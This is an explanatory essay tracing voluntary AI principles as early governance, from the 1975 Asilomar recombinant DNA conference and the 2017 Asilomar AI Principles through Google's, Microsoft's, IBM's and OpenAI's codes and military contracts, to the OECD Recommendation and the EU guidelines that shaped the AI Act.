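# Voluntary AI principles as early governance, from Asilomar to company ethics codes

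## From the 1975 Asilomar conference to the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles

Voluntary AI principles are published statements of how people should build and use artificial intelligence. Researchers, companies, governments and campaign groups issued scores of them between 2016 and 2021. Most are principle sets, which are short lists of general statements, for instance that AI systems should be safe or that their benefits should reach everyone. They are a kind of soft law, meaning written norms that are intended to guide conduct but are not legally enforceable in themselves. Someone who breaks a principle faces embarrassment rather than a fine or a lawsuit, though they may also lose the support of a funder or employer that has made the principle a condition of that support.

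Soft law came first in AI for practical reasons. When the early lists of principles appeared, no country had a general AI statute. Legislation takes years, and machine learning was changing so fast that a law written for the systems of 2016 might have been out of date by the time it took effect. The people who understood the technology best worked for the companies and university laboratories building it, and experts can agree on a page of principles in a few days. Blue and Hogan (2024) point out in *Getting democracy wrong* that such guidelines are often promoted as a flexible alternative to regulation or a prototype for it, while critics see them as a way to sidestep it. Both sides cite the same precedent, a 1975 meeting of biologists in California.

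### The 1975 conference

The biologists were worried about recombinant DNA, which is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was preparing to combine genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumors in hamsters, with bacterial DNA. One plan was to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that a microbiologist telephoned Berg to object, and that Berg, after asking around, postponed that part of the work. By 1973 joining DNA had become much easier, and scientists at a conference on nucleic acids asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy put Berg in charge.

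In its July 1974 report, Berg's committee asked scientists worldwide to voluntarily hold off from two kinds of experiment: those that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and those that would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside a cell. It also proposed a way to end the pause, asking the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to write guidelines and calling for an international meeting early the next year.

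About 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference center in Pacific Grove from February 24 to 27, 1975. One working group proposed detailed categories of restriction, but James Watson, who had sat on Berg's committee, now wanted the pause to end without them. The organizers wrote a draft statement overnight and put it to a show of hands on the last morning. By Fredrickson's account, only four or five people, including Watson, voted against it.

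*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) held that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, and defined four levels. Minimal risk called for lab coats and no eating at the bench. Low risk added a ban on pipetting by mouth, and safety cabinets for work likely to produce aerosols. Moderate risk required negative air pressure in the laboratory, and bacteria and carrier DNA with little capacity to multiply outside the laboratory. High risk required air locks, showers on leaving, and treatment of exhaust air and waste. The statement assigned random fragments of primate DNA to moderate risk, while most DNA from cold-blooded animals could go to low risk with the safest carriers available. Some work had to wait, such as cloning toxin genes or growing more than ten liters of a culture able to make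 harmful products. These assignments were provisional, and the organizers expected to move them up or down as evidence came in.

The day after the meeting ended, NIH's new advisory committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Full guidelines followed on June 23, 1976. The announcement by NIH (1976) describes them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations and applies them to the agency's own laboratories and to its grantees and contractors, some 25,000 recipients in all. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director who issued them, stresses in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they were "guidelines, not regulations," but a laboratory that depended on NIH grants could hardly ignore them. He also writes that he would not delay the guidelines, partly because the voluntary agreements were losing influence over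 scientists by 1976. Congress considered a dozen bills to regulate the research, some of which would also have covered private laboratories, but passed none.

### How far the analogy holds

Admirers of the conference point to its safety record. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Berg's remark, made 33 years afterward, that countless experiments had gone ahead "without reported incident." But within a few years of the conference, specialists in infection had persuaded their colleagues that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into an epidemic germ, and from January 1979 NIH exempted many experiments and relaxed containment for others. If the danger was small to begin with, this clean record does not show that containment prevented anything. The episode does show that a scientific field can accept burdensome limits on its own work before anyone has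 been hurt, and can loosen them when the evidence changes.

The bigger difficulty for AI is enforcement. In 1975 the field was small and mostly academic, and a public agency controlled its funding. Berg said in Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference* that most recombinant DNA researchers worked in public institutions and could speak freely together, whereas most AI scientists work for private companies. The 1975 attendance list supports this, with only a handful of names from company laboratories such as those of Merck, General Electric and Searle. No agency funds the leading AI companies' research as NIH funded molecular biology, so none can make following a conference statement a condition of their funding.

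Commercial interests were already present in 1975, though. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) shows that Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic techniques three months before the meeting, and that Berg knew of the effort. In the later race to clone the insulin gene, a University of California laboratory broke the rules. This breach complicates the case for Asilomar as a model for AI principles, which have faced commercial pressure from the start. It suggests that compliance began to weaken once large sums of money were involved, even with a public funder watching.

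The people making rules for genetic engineering also had something physical to contain. Vermeer's (2024) study for the research organization RAND, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, finds that intangible things are far harder to govern than physical ones. The study concludes that no past technology is a perfect guide, but that the genetics model might suit AI that is easy to obtain but dangerous.

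Another criticism concerns who took part in the conference. While it was under way, Science for the People, an activist group of scientists, circulated a letter in which it argued that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone and that the public had to take part in the decision. Participants never formally discussed the letter. According to *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021), the biologists recast a social question as a technical one that only they could credibly discuss, and technology companies now do the same with AI. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that such self-regulation protects scientists' autonomy for a while but creates distrust later.

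The organizers did invite sixteen journalists and a panel of lawyers, who told the scientists bluntly that government would have a say. NIH also held a public hearing before it issued the guidelines, and made some changes afterward. But by then the scientists had already limited the debate to laboratory safety, leaving out who should own the technology and what people should use it for. Blue and Hogan report that when many of the organizers gathered again 25 years later, the participants judged that the original model no longer fit, partly because commercial interests had undermined the case for scientists governing themselves.

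### An open letter and an industry partnership

People worried about advanced AI still looked to the 1975 conference as a precedent. In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, released a 67-page study of the conference by Katja Grace. MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that the study aimed to find out whether the usual account of the conference's success was true and what the conference might teach about AI.

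The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had already begun to organize the field. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial AI*. The attached agenda listed research topics in economics, law and ethics, and four problems for computer scientists: verification (whether engineers built the system correctly), validity (whether they built the right system), security against attack, and control (whether people can correct a system once it is running). The letter called for research and set no limits on anyone's conduct, so it was easy to sign. FLI's *AI Open Letter Signatories* (2016) describes how staff confirmed some signatures by contacting the person or finding a public declaration. These checks established who had signed, but the letter contained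 little that a signatory's later behavior could be checked against.

In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit forum for research and discussion. Apple joined a few months later. Members subscribed to tenets that included seeking to benefit and empower as many people as possible, keeping research open to discussion, and opposing uses of AI that would violate human rights. Campaign groups also joined. One of them, the digital rights organization Access Now, resigned in October 2020, saying it had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now had also come to favor an outright ban on facial recognition and similar technologies that enable mass surveillance, which put it increasingly at odds with the Partnership's approach.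 Because the Partnership needed the companies as members, it was badly placed to call for bans on their products, and Access Now had no way to put pressure on it except by resigning.

### Drafting the 2017 principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought AI researchers, executives and scholars from other fields to Asilomar. The venue invited comparison with the 1975 conference, but this time there was no pause on research to lift, and no funder was waiting for rules.

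The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the principles were drafted. The organizers read existing reports on AI, compiled a long list of views on how to manage it, and looked for overlap to produce a shorter list of draft principles. They surveyed the attendees before the meeting and revised the draft heavily in response. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles, added some, reworded others, and in several cases produced competing versions of the same one. A final survey measured support for each version, and every published principle was supported by at least 90% of participants.

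That is a demanding threshold, but it measured agreement only among people FLI had invited. It also shaped the text, because if one attendee in ten can block a principle, the surviving wording will tend to be something that people who disagree can all accept.

Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists the resulting 23 principles in three groups. The five under "Research Issues" cover the goal of research, its funding, links with policy-makers, a culture of trust, and competition between developers: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." The thirteen under "Ethics and Values" range from safety and privacy to shared prosperity and human control. Under the value alignment principle, highly autonomous systems should have goals and behaviors that people can be sure will "align with human values throughout their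 operation." The weapons principle reads, in full, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." Principle 14, on shared benefit, repeats almost word for word the Partnership on AI's phrase about benefiting and empowering as many people as possible.

The last five principles, titled "Longer-term Issues," set the list apart from most later corporate lists, such as Google's AI Principles of 2018, because they treat machines far more capable than people as a real possibility. Systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number "must be subject to strict safety and control measures." Developers should build superintelligence only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals," and for all humanity "rather than one state or organization."

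The principle on self-improvement shows how much signatories committed to. It uses "must" where most of the list uses "should," and whoever signs it accepts that ordinary engineering practice is not enough for systems designed to improve themselves rapidly. That is a real commitment but a limited one, because the principle leaves open whether a system that merely helps engineers write its successor counts as "designed to" improve itself, how fast is rapid, which measures are strict, who checks them, and what happens if they fail. A biologist working with monkey DNA in 1975 could look up the required level of containment and see what equipment to buy, but an AI developer in 2017 had no comparable rules to consult. This is partly because nobody yet knew what the right measures were, but the biologists did not know either, and they wrote rules that they said were provisional.

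### Signatures, objections and what followed

More than 1,500 people had signed the Asilomar AI Principles by January 31, 2017, according to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2017). The total on FLI's page later reached 5,720, including 1,797 AI and robotics researchers. Signatories included the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and senior researchers at IBM. They signed as individuals, so a chief scientist's signature did not bind the company.

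Some signatories had reservations about the principles or interpreted them differently. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, accepted the principle against assuming upper limits on AI's capabilities but told FLI that it bothered him, because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was imminent and so to distract from job losses and terrorism. On value alignment, Anca Dragan of Berkeley spoke of telling machines to optimize for "the world we actually want," while Francesca Rossi of IBM had in mind a system that shares the values of the person working with it. These are different engineering goals, and they could conflict when a user wants something that is bad for everyone else.

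Bill Hibbard, who had attended the Puerto Rico meeting but was not invited to Asilomar, refused to sign the principles. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) observed that only two principles dealt with transparency, one covering the causes of harm and the other judicial decisions. He wanted developers to disclose the purpose and workings of all advanced AI systems. Otherwise, he argued, the public had to trust "technology elites" to follow the principles and to settle their ambiguities reasonably. He anticipated the reply that openness would help malicious developers. He answered that data was a greater barrier to them than algorithms, and that respectable firms also hide things, as Volkswagen did with its emissions software. He acknowledged that companies would lose considerable competitive advantage under his proposal. His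 objection is central to soft law because, where no regulator can inspect, outsiders can hold signatories only to what they can see.

California's legislature adopted a resolution supporting the Asilomar AI Principles in August 2018, and a second came before it in June 2023. The State of California's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), the text of the second resolution, reproduces all 23 principles and expresses support for them as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy. Resolutions of this kind record an opinion, and neither one gave developers in the state any new duties.

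Meanwhile FLI was losing patience with voluntary restraint. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter, as Blue and Hogan note, quoted the Asilomar principle that developers should plan for advanced AI "with commensurate care and resources," and said this was not happening. The scientists who paused their work in 1974 had written their rules during the pause. The call for an AI pause came six years after the AI principles, and the leading laboratories carried on training. By 2025 FLI was circulating a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. In February 2026 its co-founder Max Tegmark said that people's safety and rights should not depend on what a company decides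 for itself, and asked lawmakers to set firm legal limits.

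## Company codes since 2018 and how they held up

A company code is a set of principles that a company adopts for its own work. Its clear advantage over the Asilomar AI Principles, which people signed as individuals, is that managers can drop a project or turn away a customer because the code requires it. But the same managers can usually rewrite the code. Google has turned down work under its code and has also removed the parts that restricted such work.

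### Project Maven and Google's 2018 principles

Project Maven was a Pentagon program that used AI to identify objects in drone footage, and Google was one of its suppliers. In April 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work. Reports differ on how many people quit. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported dozens of resignations, while TechSpot later counted at least 13 and more than 4,600 petition signatures. Google told staff around the start of June that it would not renew the contract, and it published its AI principles a week later.

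*AI at Google* (2018) described the company's AI principles as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development." Their seven objectives were that AI should be socially beneficial, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be built and tested for safety, be accountable to people, incorporate privacy safeguards, uphold high standards of scientific excellence, and be available for uses that fit the other principles. For the last objective, Google said it would weigh how close a technology was to a harmful use, whether it was unique, how large its impact would be, and whether Google was selling a general-purpose tool or building something custom.

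A second list named four "applications we will not pursue." One was technology likely to cause overall harm, though Google would still go ahead where it believed the benefits would "substantially outweigh the risks." The other three had no such exception and came closer to red lines, or outright bans on particular uses. They covered weapons and other technologies made mainly to injure people, surveillance that violated international norms, and anything whose purpose went against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google added that it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

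Even the firmer bans needed interpretation. Software that labels objects in drone footage injures nobody by itself, so it is hard to tell from the text alone whether Google could have taken on Maven again. Google's managers would decide, and they had no duty to publish their reasoning. But the code did have some effect. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked government certifications for parts of the job, so the principles may not have been decisive.

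### The advisory council and the ethics researchers

On March 26, 2019, Google announced an outside panel, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, to advise it on hard questions under the principles. The council had eight members and was due to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees soon signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. On April 4, Google dissolved the council before it had met.

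The protesters had objected mainly to who sat on the council, which had only an advisory role, and Google responded by abolishing it. The company promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions but continued to interpret the code itself.

The next dispute concerned Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led a Google team that studied the ethics of AI. In 2020 they and several co-authors wrote a paper, later published as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, about the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they absorb from training text. Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. She asked who had reviewed it and what they had objected to, and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google would not meet her conditions. Google instead ended her employment immediately, in December.

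Google says that Gebru resigned and that it accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, then the head of its AI research, said the authors had submitted the paper for internal review a day before a deadline instead of the required two weeks, and had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Google also objected to an email that Gebru had sent to an internal group. Gebru says Google fired her and was censoring research critical of its products. Some colleagues supported her account, saying internal reviewers normally checked papers for confidential material and left the quality of the literature review to academic referees.

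Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. She said she had been trying to raise concerns about Gebru's dismissal and about race and gender inequity. Both accounts could be true, since gathering such evidence might well have broken the rules. The 2018 principles had promised "open inquiry," but the managers responsible for the products could decide whether criticism of those products met the standard for publication.

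### The rewrite of February 2025

On February 4, 2025 Google replaced the seven objectives and four exclusions with three broad tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025) set the deleted section beside its replacement. The main changes were these:

| Subject | June 2018 | February 2025 |
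|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google will not build weapons, or anything else "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" | No specific rule |
| Surveillance | Google will not build tools that "gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms" | No specific rule |
| International law and human rights | Google will not build technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | Google will use "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its work with such principles |
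| Other risky uses | Google will proceed only if it believes the benefits substantially outweigh the risks | Google will assess whether the benefits substantially outweigh the risks |

The promise to weigh benefits against harms remains, and it now applies to weapons and surveillance as well. Such a promise does not rule out any use in advance.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, co-wrote *Responsible AI*, the company's post announcing the change. The post gave as reasons that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, that governments and standards bodies had published their own frameworks, and that there was now a global competition for leadership in AI. It said democracies should win that competition, with companies and governments working together on aims that included national security. Hassabis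 told Axios in *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) that "our values and our intent has not changed."

The competition argument supports doing more defense work, but the old code already allowed plenty of that. The argument does not explain why Google had to drop the ban on technology meant to injure people. The argument about general-purpose technology is better. The 2018 ban depended on a product's "principal purpose," and a model that can draft emails, write code and analyze intelligence reports does not have one. Google might have been able to sell such a model to the Pentagon without breaking the old rule.

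Google had already made a comparable deal with another government in 2021, while its 2018 pledges were in force. It and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli state. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reports that the contract barred the companies from denying service to particular government bodies. Google has said that the work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads. But such a term limited Google's ability to enforce its code years before the company changed the wording.

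### What Google has agreed with the US military since

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting," according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which drew on more than 400 pages of records that The Intercept had obtained through a lawsuit. In December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its personnel that ran on Google's Gemini models. Constantin (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* that this growth took six months.

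Google still turned some work down. In February 2026 it pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, although its proposal had advanced. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

In late April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose," just after more than 600 employees had asked Pichai in an open letter to refuse. Under the contract, the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Lawyers interviewed for Beatrice Nolan's Fortune article *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) said this wording did not bind the Pentagon. One of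 them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, added that Google would have to remove technical safeguards that interfered with a lawful use. "Lawful" also permits more than it may seem to, because US agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers and have AI combine it into detailed profiles.

On May 1 the War Department, as the Trump administration now calls the Defense Department, announced similar agreements with eight companies. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle, SpaceX and Reflection.

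In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner, a researcher who campaigned against Google's deal and then resigned, connects the drone contest to the classified contract. Turner accepts that Google's ethics review can stop a project, at least sometimes. But reviewers can only weigh harms that they know about. They can see what a drone-swarm contest is for, whereas under an "any lawful purpose" contract the customer decides on the uses later and may keep them secret. Google replied to critics in a statement to the BBC, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), that it follows a consistent process for public-sector contracts, including compliance with its AI principles. That may be correct, because the principles no longer contain a rule that this contract would break.

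Staff pressure worked in 2018 but failed eight years later, and Nolan's reporting suggests why. Layoffs had made employees easier to replace, and Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists that the Maven protesters had used. Competitors had accepted the same terms. The government had labeled Anthropic, the one developer that refused them, a "supply chain risk" and told the military and its contractors to stop using its products. The open letter drew about a thousand signatures, compared with more than 4,600 for the Maven petition.

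Dissent continued after the signing. In May, DeepMind's UK staff voted to unionize (Nolan 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October over the company's work for the US and Israeli militaries, and spoke publicly despite a contract that barred her from ever criticizing Google. Breese reports that in early November Google told its UK staff it would not enforce that clause against people who had left. This lowered the risk for former UK employees who speak out, but did not change any military contract.

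The 2018 employee protest also gave Google a reputation as an unreliable military supplier, which took the company years to overcome. In March 2026, some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven, according to a news report that Turner quotes.

### Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI

Microsoft published six principles in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. They are much like Google's objectives, but Microsoft stood out for the internal bodies and rules it built around them. The Aether Committee, a group of researchers, engineers and lawyers, advises the company's leaders. The Office of Responsible AI, set up in 2019, writes internal rules and reviews sensitive uses. The Responsible AI Standard, whose second version Microsoft made public in June 2022, breaks the principles down into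 17 goals with requirements for product teams, starting with an assessment of how a system could affect people.

At least one product changed as a result. When Microsoft published the standard, it announced that it would withdraw Azure Face features meant to infer a person's emotional state, gender or age from a picture. It said experts disagreed about what "emotions" are and how well facial expressions reveal them. New customers lost access immediately, and existing customers had a year to stop using the features. Most company codes have no documented result this specific, and engineers could trace this one to written requirements.

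Microsoft's system for putting its AI principles into practice depended on staff it could dismiss. In March 2023, as it was rushing to put OpenAI's models into its products, the company laid off its ethics and society team, which helped designers apply the principles. The team had about 30 people in 2020, but an earlier reorganization had left it with seven. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which wrote the rules, and said it was still investing in the work. But product teams lost colleagues who could help them turn general principles into engineering decisions.

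IBM, by contrast, asked for legislation. Its 2018 principles held that AI should augment human intelligence, that data and the insights from it belong to their creator, and that AI should be transparent and explainable. In January 2020 it added a call for "precision regulation," meaning rules that vary with the risk of a particular use instead of covering the whole technology. Companies would have to appoint an AI ethics official, tell people when they are dealing with AI, be able to explain its decisions, and test it for bias. IBM, which sells to other businesses, would also gain from a law that left low-risk uses alone. Still, by asking for binding rules, it conceded that its own promises were not enough.

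In June 2020 IBM told Congress it would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition software. Three years later it was working on a British government biometrics platform that included face matching for the police. IBM said this was consistent with its pledge because the system was not general-purpose and did not support mass surveillance. The qualifier "general-purpose" had allowed IBM to take the contract.

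In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI makes a promise that is unusual among these codes. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start assisting it. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The commitment is meant to prevent a race that leaves no time for safety precautions. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

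OpenAI itself judges a rival's odds of building AGI and whether the rival is safety-conscious enough, and the Charter gives rivals no way to invoke the clause. In 2026 there was no public sign that OpenAI had acted on the clause, and it was competing hard with Google and Anthropic. It has treated other commitments flexibly. In January 2024 it removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policies. In 2026 it publicly backed Anthropic's refusal to drop limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, then signed its own Pentagon deal for "all lawful use." After a backlash from staff and customers, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Neither episode triggered the clause, but giving up a race to build AGI would be a far bigger sacrifice for OpenAI than giving up one contract.

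### Ethics boards

Some companies have tried to give part of this judgment to an ethics board that advises on their products. Google agreed to create one when it bought DeepMind in 2014, but it never disclosed the members. The sale also came with a promise that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes, according to Hassabis, whom Turner quotes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. DeepMind's founders later sought a separate legal structure with a semi-independent board, and Pichai refused.

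Hassabis concluded that formal structures were overrated. He thought a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the ..." and he preferred to build trust with Google's leaders and have a say when safety questions came up. The collapse of Google's 2019 council gives this view some support. But an informal say can be lost when the person who has it leaves. By August 2026 Hassabis was DeepMind's outgoing chief executive (Nolan 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). The same month, Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs department, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

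Turner had proposed something in between. His 25-page plan called for a seven-member review body chosen by Google's chief scientist, with two seats for the cloud division that sells the contracts. The body could not have vetoed a deal, but a yearly report to AI staff would have disclosed when executives overrode it. Executives could not have dissolved the body without giving notice and disclosing its outstanding findings. Hassabis passed the plan to senior policy staff. Turner never received their assessment, but acknowledges that there may have been a legitimate reason. The plan would have made it harder for Google to ignore its reviewers quietly, though it relied on employees who read the report having some leverage.

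Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018 that could only advise the company. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras because the technology was not reliable enough, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a small trial of Taser-armed drones for police. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones to stop mass shootings. Nine of the board's twelve members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

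The board's resignation therefore had more effect than its vote, but the members could not use that form of pressure again. Axon replaced the board with a new advisory council. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list, the kind of use the original board had advised against.

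## Government principles and what comparisons of them found, 2018 to 2024

Between 2018 and 2021, governments and international bodies endorsed several sets of AI principles. Governments that have agreed on a joint text need each other's consent to change it, whereas a company can rewrite its ethics code on its own. Governments can also turn the text into law. None of the sets was enforceable when it came out, but parts of two of them later appeared in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law regulating AI.

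### The OECD principles and a borrowed definition

In 2018, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, formed a group of more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and campaign groups. The group met four times. The OECD drew on its work for the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, which ministers adopted on May 22, 2019.

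The Recommendation contains five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI:

1. AI should serve inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.
2. It should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.
3. People should know when they are dealing with AI, and those it harms should get enough information to challenge the result.
4. Systems should be robust, secure and safe.
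5. The people responsible should answer for how a system works and keep its data and decisions traceable.

Five further recommendations are that governments should invest in AI research, support shared resources such as data and computing infrastructure, adapt their rules and let developers test systems in controlled settings, prepare workers for change, and cooperate internationally, including on technical standards.

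The principles are loosely worded. They call for information "appropriate to the context," explanations "where feasible and useful," and, four times, conduct consistent with the state of the art. Some of this vagueness is reasonable, because a hospital and a video game studio could hardly follow the same detailed rule. But it also lets almost any developer say it complies.

Forty-two countries initially signed up to the OECD's AI principles: the organization's 36 members at the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. The law firm White & Case's *AI Watch* counts 46 governments by July 2021. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD's. The G20 version kept the call to respect "democratic values," which suggests that governments could endorse the text without agreeing on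 what it required.

OECD recommendations are not legally binding. The OECD describes them as a political commitment and expects adherents to "do their best" to carry them out. Its five-year review of its AI Recommendation concluded in 2024 that adherents were implementing it and that it remained fully relevant. However, the OECD was reviewing its own text, and a country that did little to implement it faced no penalty.

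The review also led to a revision on May 3, 2024, partly in response to generative AI. The new text mentions misinformation, deliberate misuse and environmental sustainability. It says there should be ways to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. It also moves traceability and risk management under accountability.

The OECD influenced law most clearly through its definition of an AI system. The 2019 version described a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by humans. In November 2023, the OECD dropped the requirement that humans set the objectives, since a system can also have implicit ones. It also added that the system "infers" from its input how to produce outputs, and listed "content" among the outputs to make clear that the definition covers generative AI.

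The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act relied on a list of programming techniques to define AI. The final Act replaced the list with a definition that follows the OECD's 2023 version almost phrase by phrase. The OECD had also borrowed from the Commission, whose draft already included "content" among the outputs of AI systems.

This definition only explains what the Recommendation is about, but in the Act it determines who has to comply. According to the Act's preamble, the definition excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a program that applies a fixed tax table is exempt, while a credit model that has learned from past loans is not. Lawmakers had a practical reason to borrow the definition, since companies that sell in many countries would rather not face a different one in each. The Act adopted none of the Recommendation's five principles as directly.

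### The EU guidelines and the AI Act

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people from companies, universities and civil society to a High-Level Expert Group on AI. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, later accused the group of helping industry delay regulation. The group published draft guidelines that December and the final version on April 8, 2019. The draft received more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, but cover only ethics and robustness.

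The guidelines start from the ethical principles of respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, meaning that people can understand how a system works and who answers for it. The group derived seven requirements from these four principles, then turned the requirements into a list of assessment questions for developers and for organizations that use AI. One question was whether a system had a stop button or another way to abort an operation safely. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* describes plans to test the list from summer 2019 and revise it in early 2020. The final version came out in July 2020, with an online questionnaire. Filling it in was voluntary, and companies could keep their answers private.

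The AI Act turned parts of all seven requirements into duties, though mostly for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit, education and policing:

| Requirement of 2019 | Main duties in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to oversee, override and stop a high-risk system |
| Technical robustness and safety | Providers must manage risks and reach suitable levels of accuracy and cybersecurity |
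| Privacy and data governance | Providers must control the quality of training data; privacy remains mainly a matter for EU data protection law |
| Transparency | Providers must supply instructions and tell people when they are talking to a machine; people can ask for an explanation of some decisions |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Providers must look for harmful bias in their data; public bodies and some companies must assess effects on fundamental rights |
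| Societal and environmental well-being | Most developers of general-purpose models must document energy use; little else is compulsory |
| Accountability | Providers must keep records and show that they conform before they sell |

A company that breaks the Act's high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 14 requires a stop button "or a similar procedure" as part of human oversight, an idea that began as a question on a voluntary list.

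The seven requirements are listed only in the preamble, as non-binding principles that should serve as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. A preamble can help a court interpret a law, but it creates no duty by itself. Article 95, which encourages such codes, also mentions the guidelines as something companies may choose to apply. So the maker of an AI system that is not high-risk has no general duty under the Act to make it fair or good for society.

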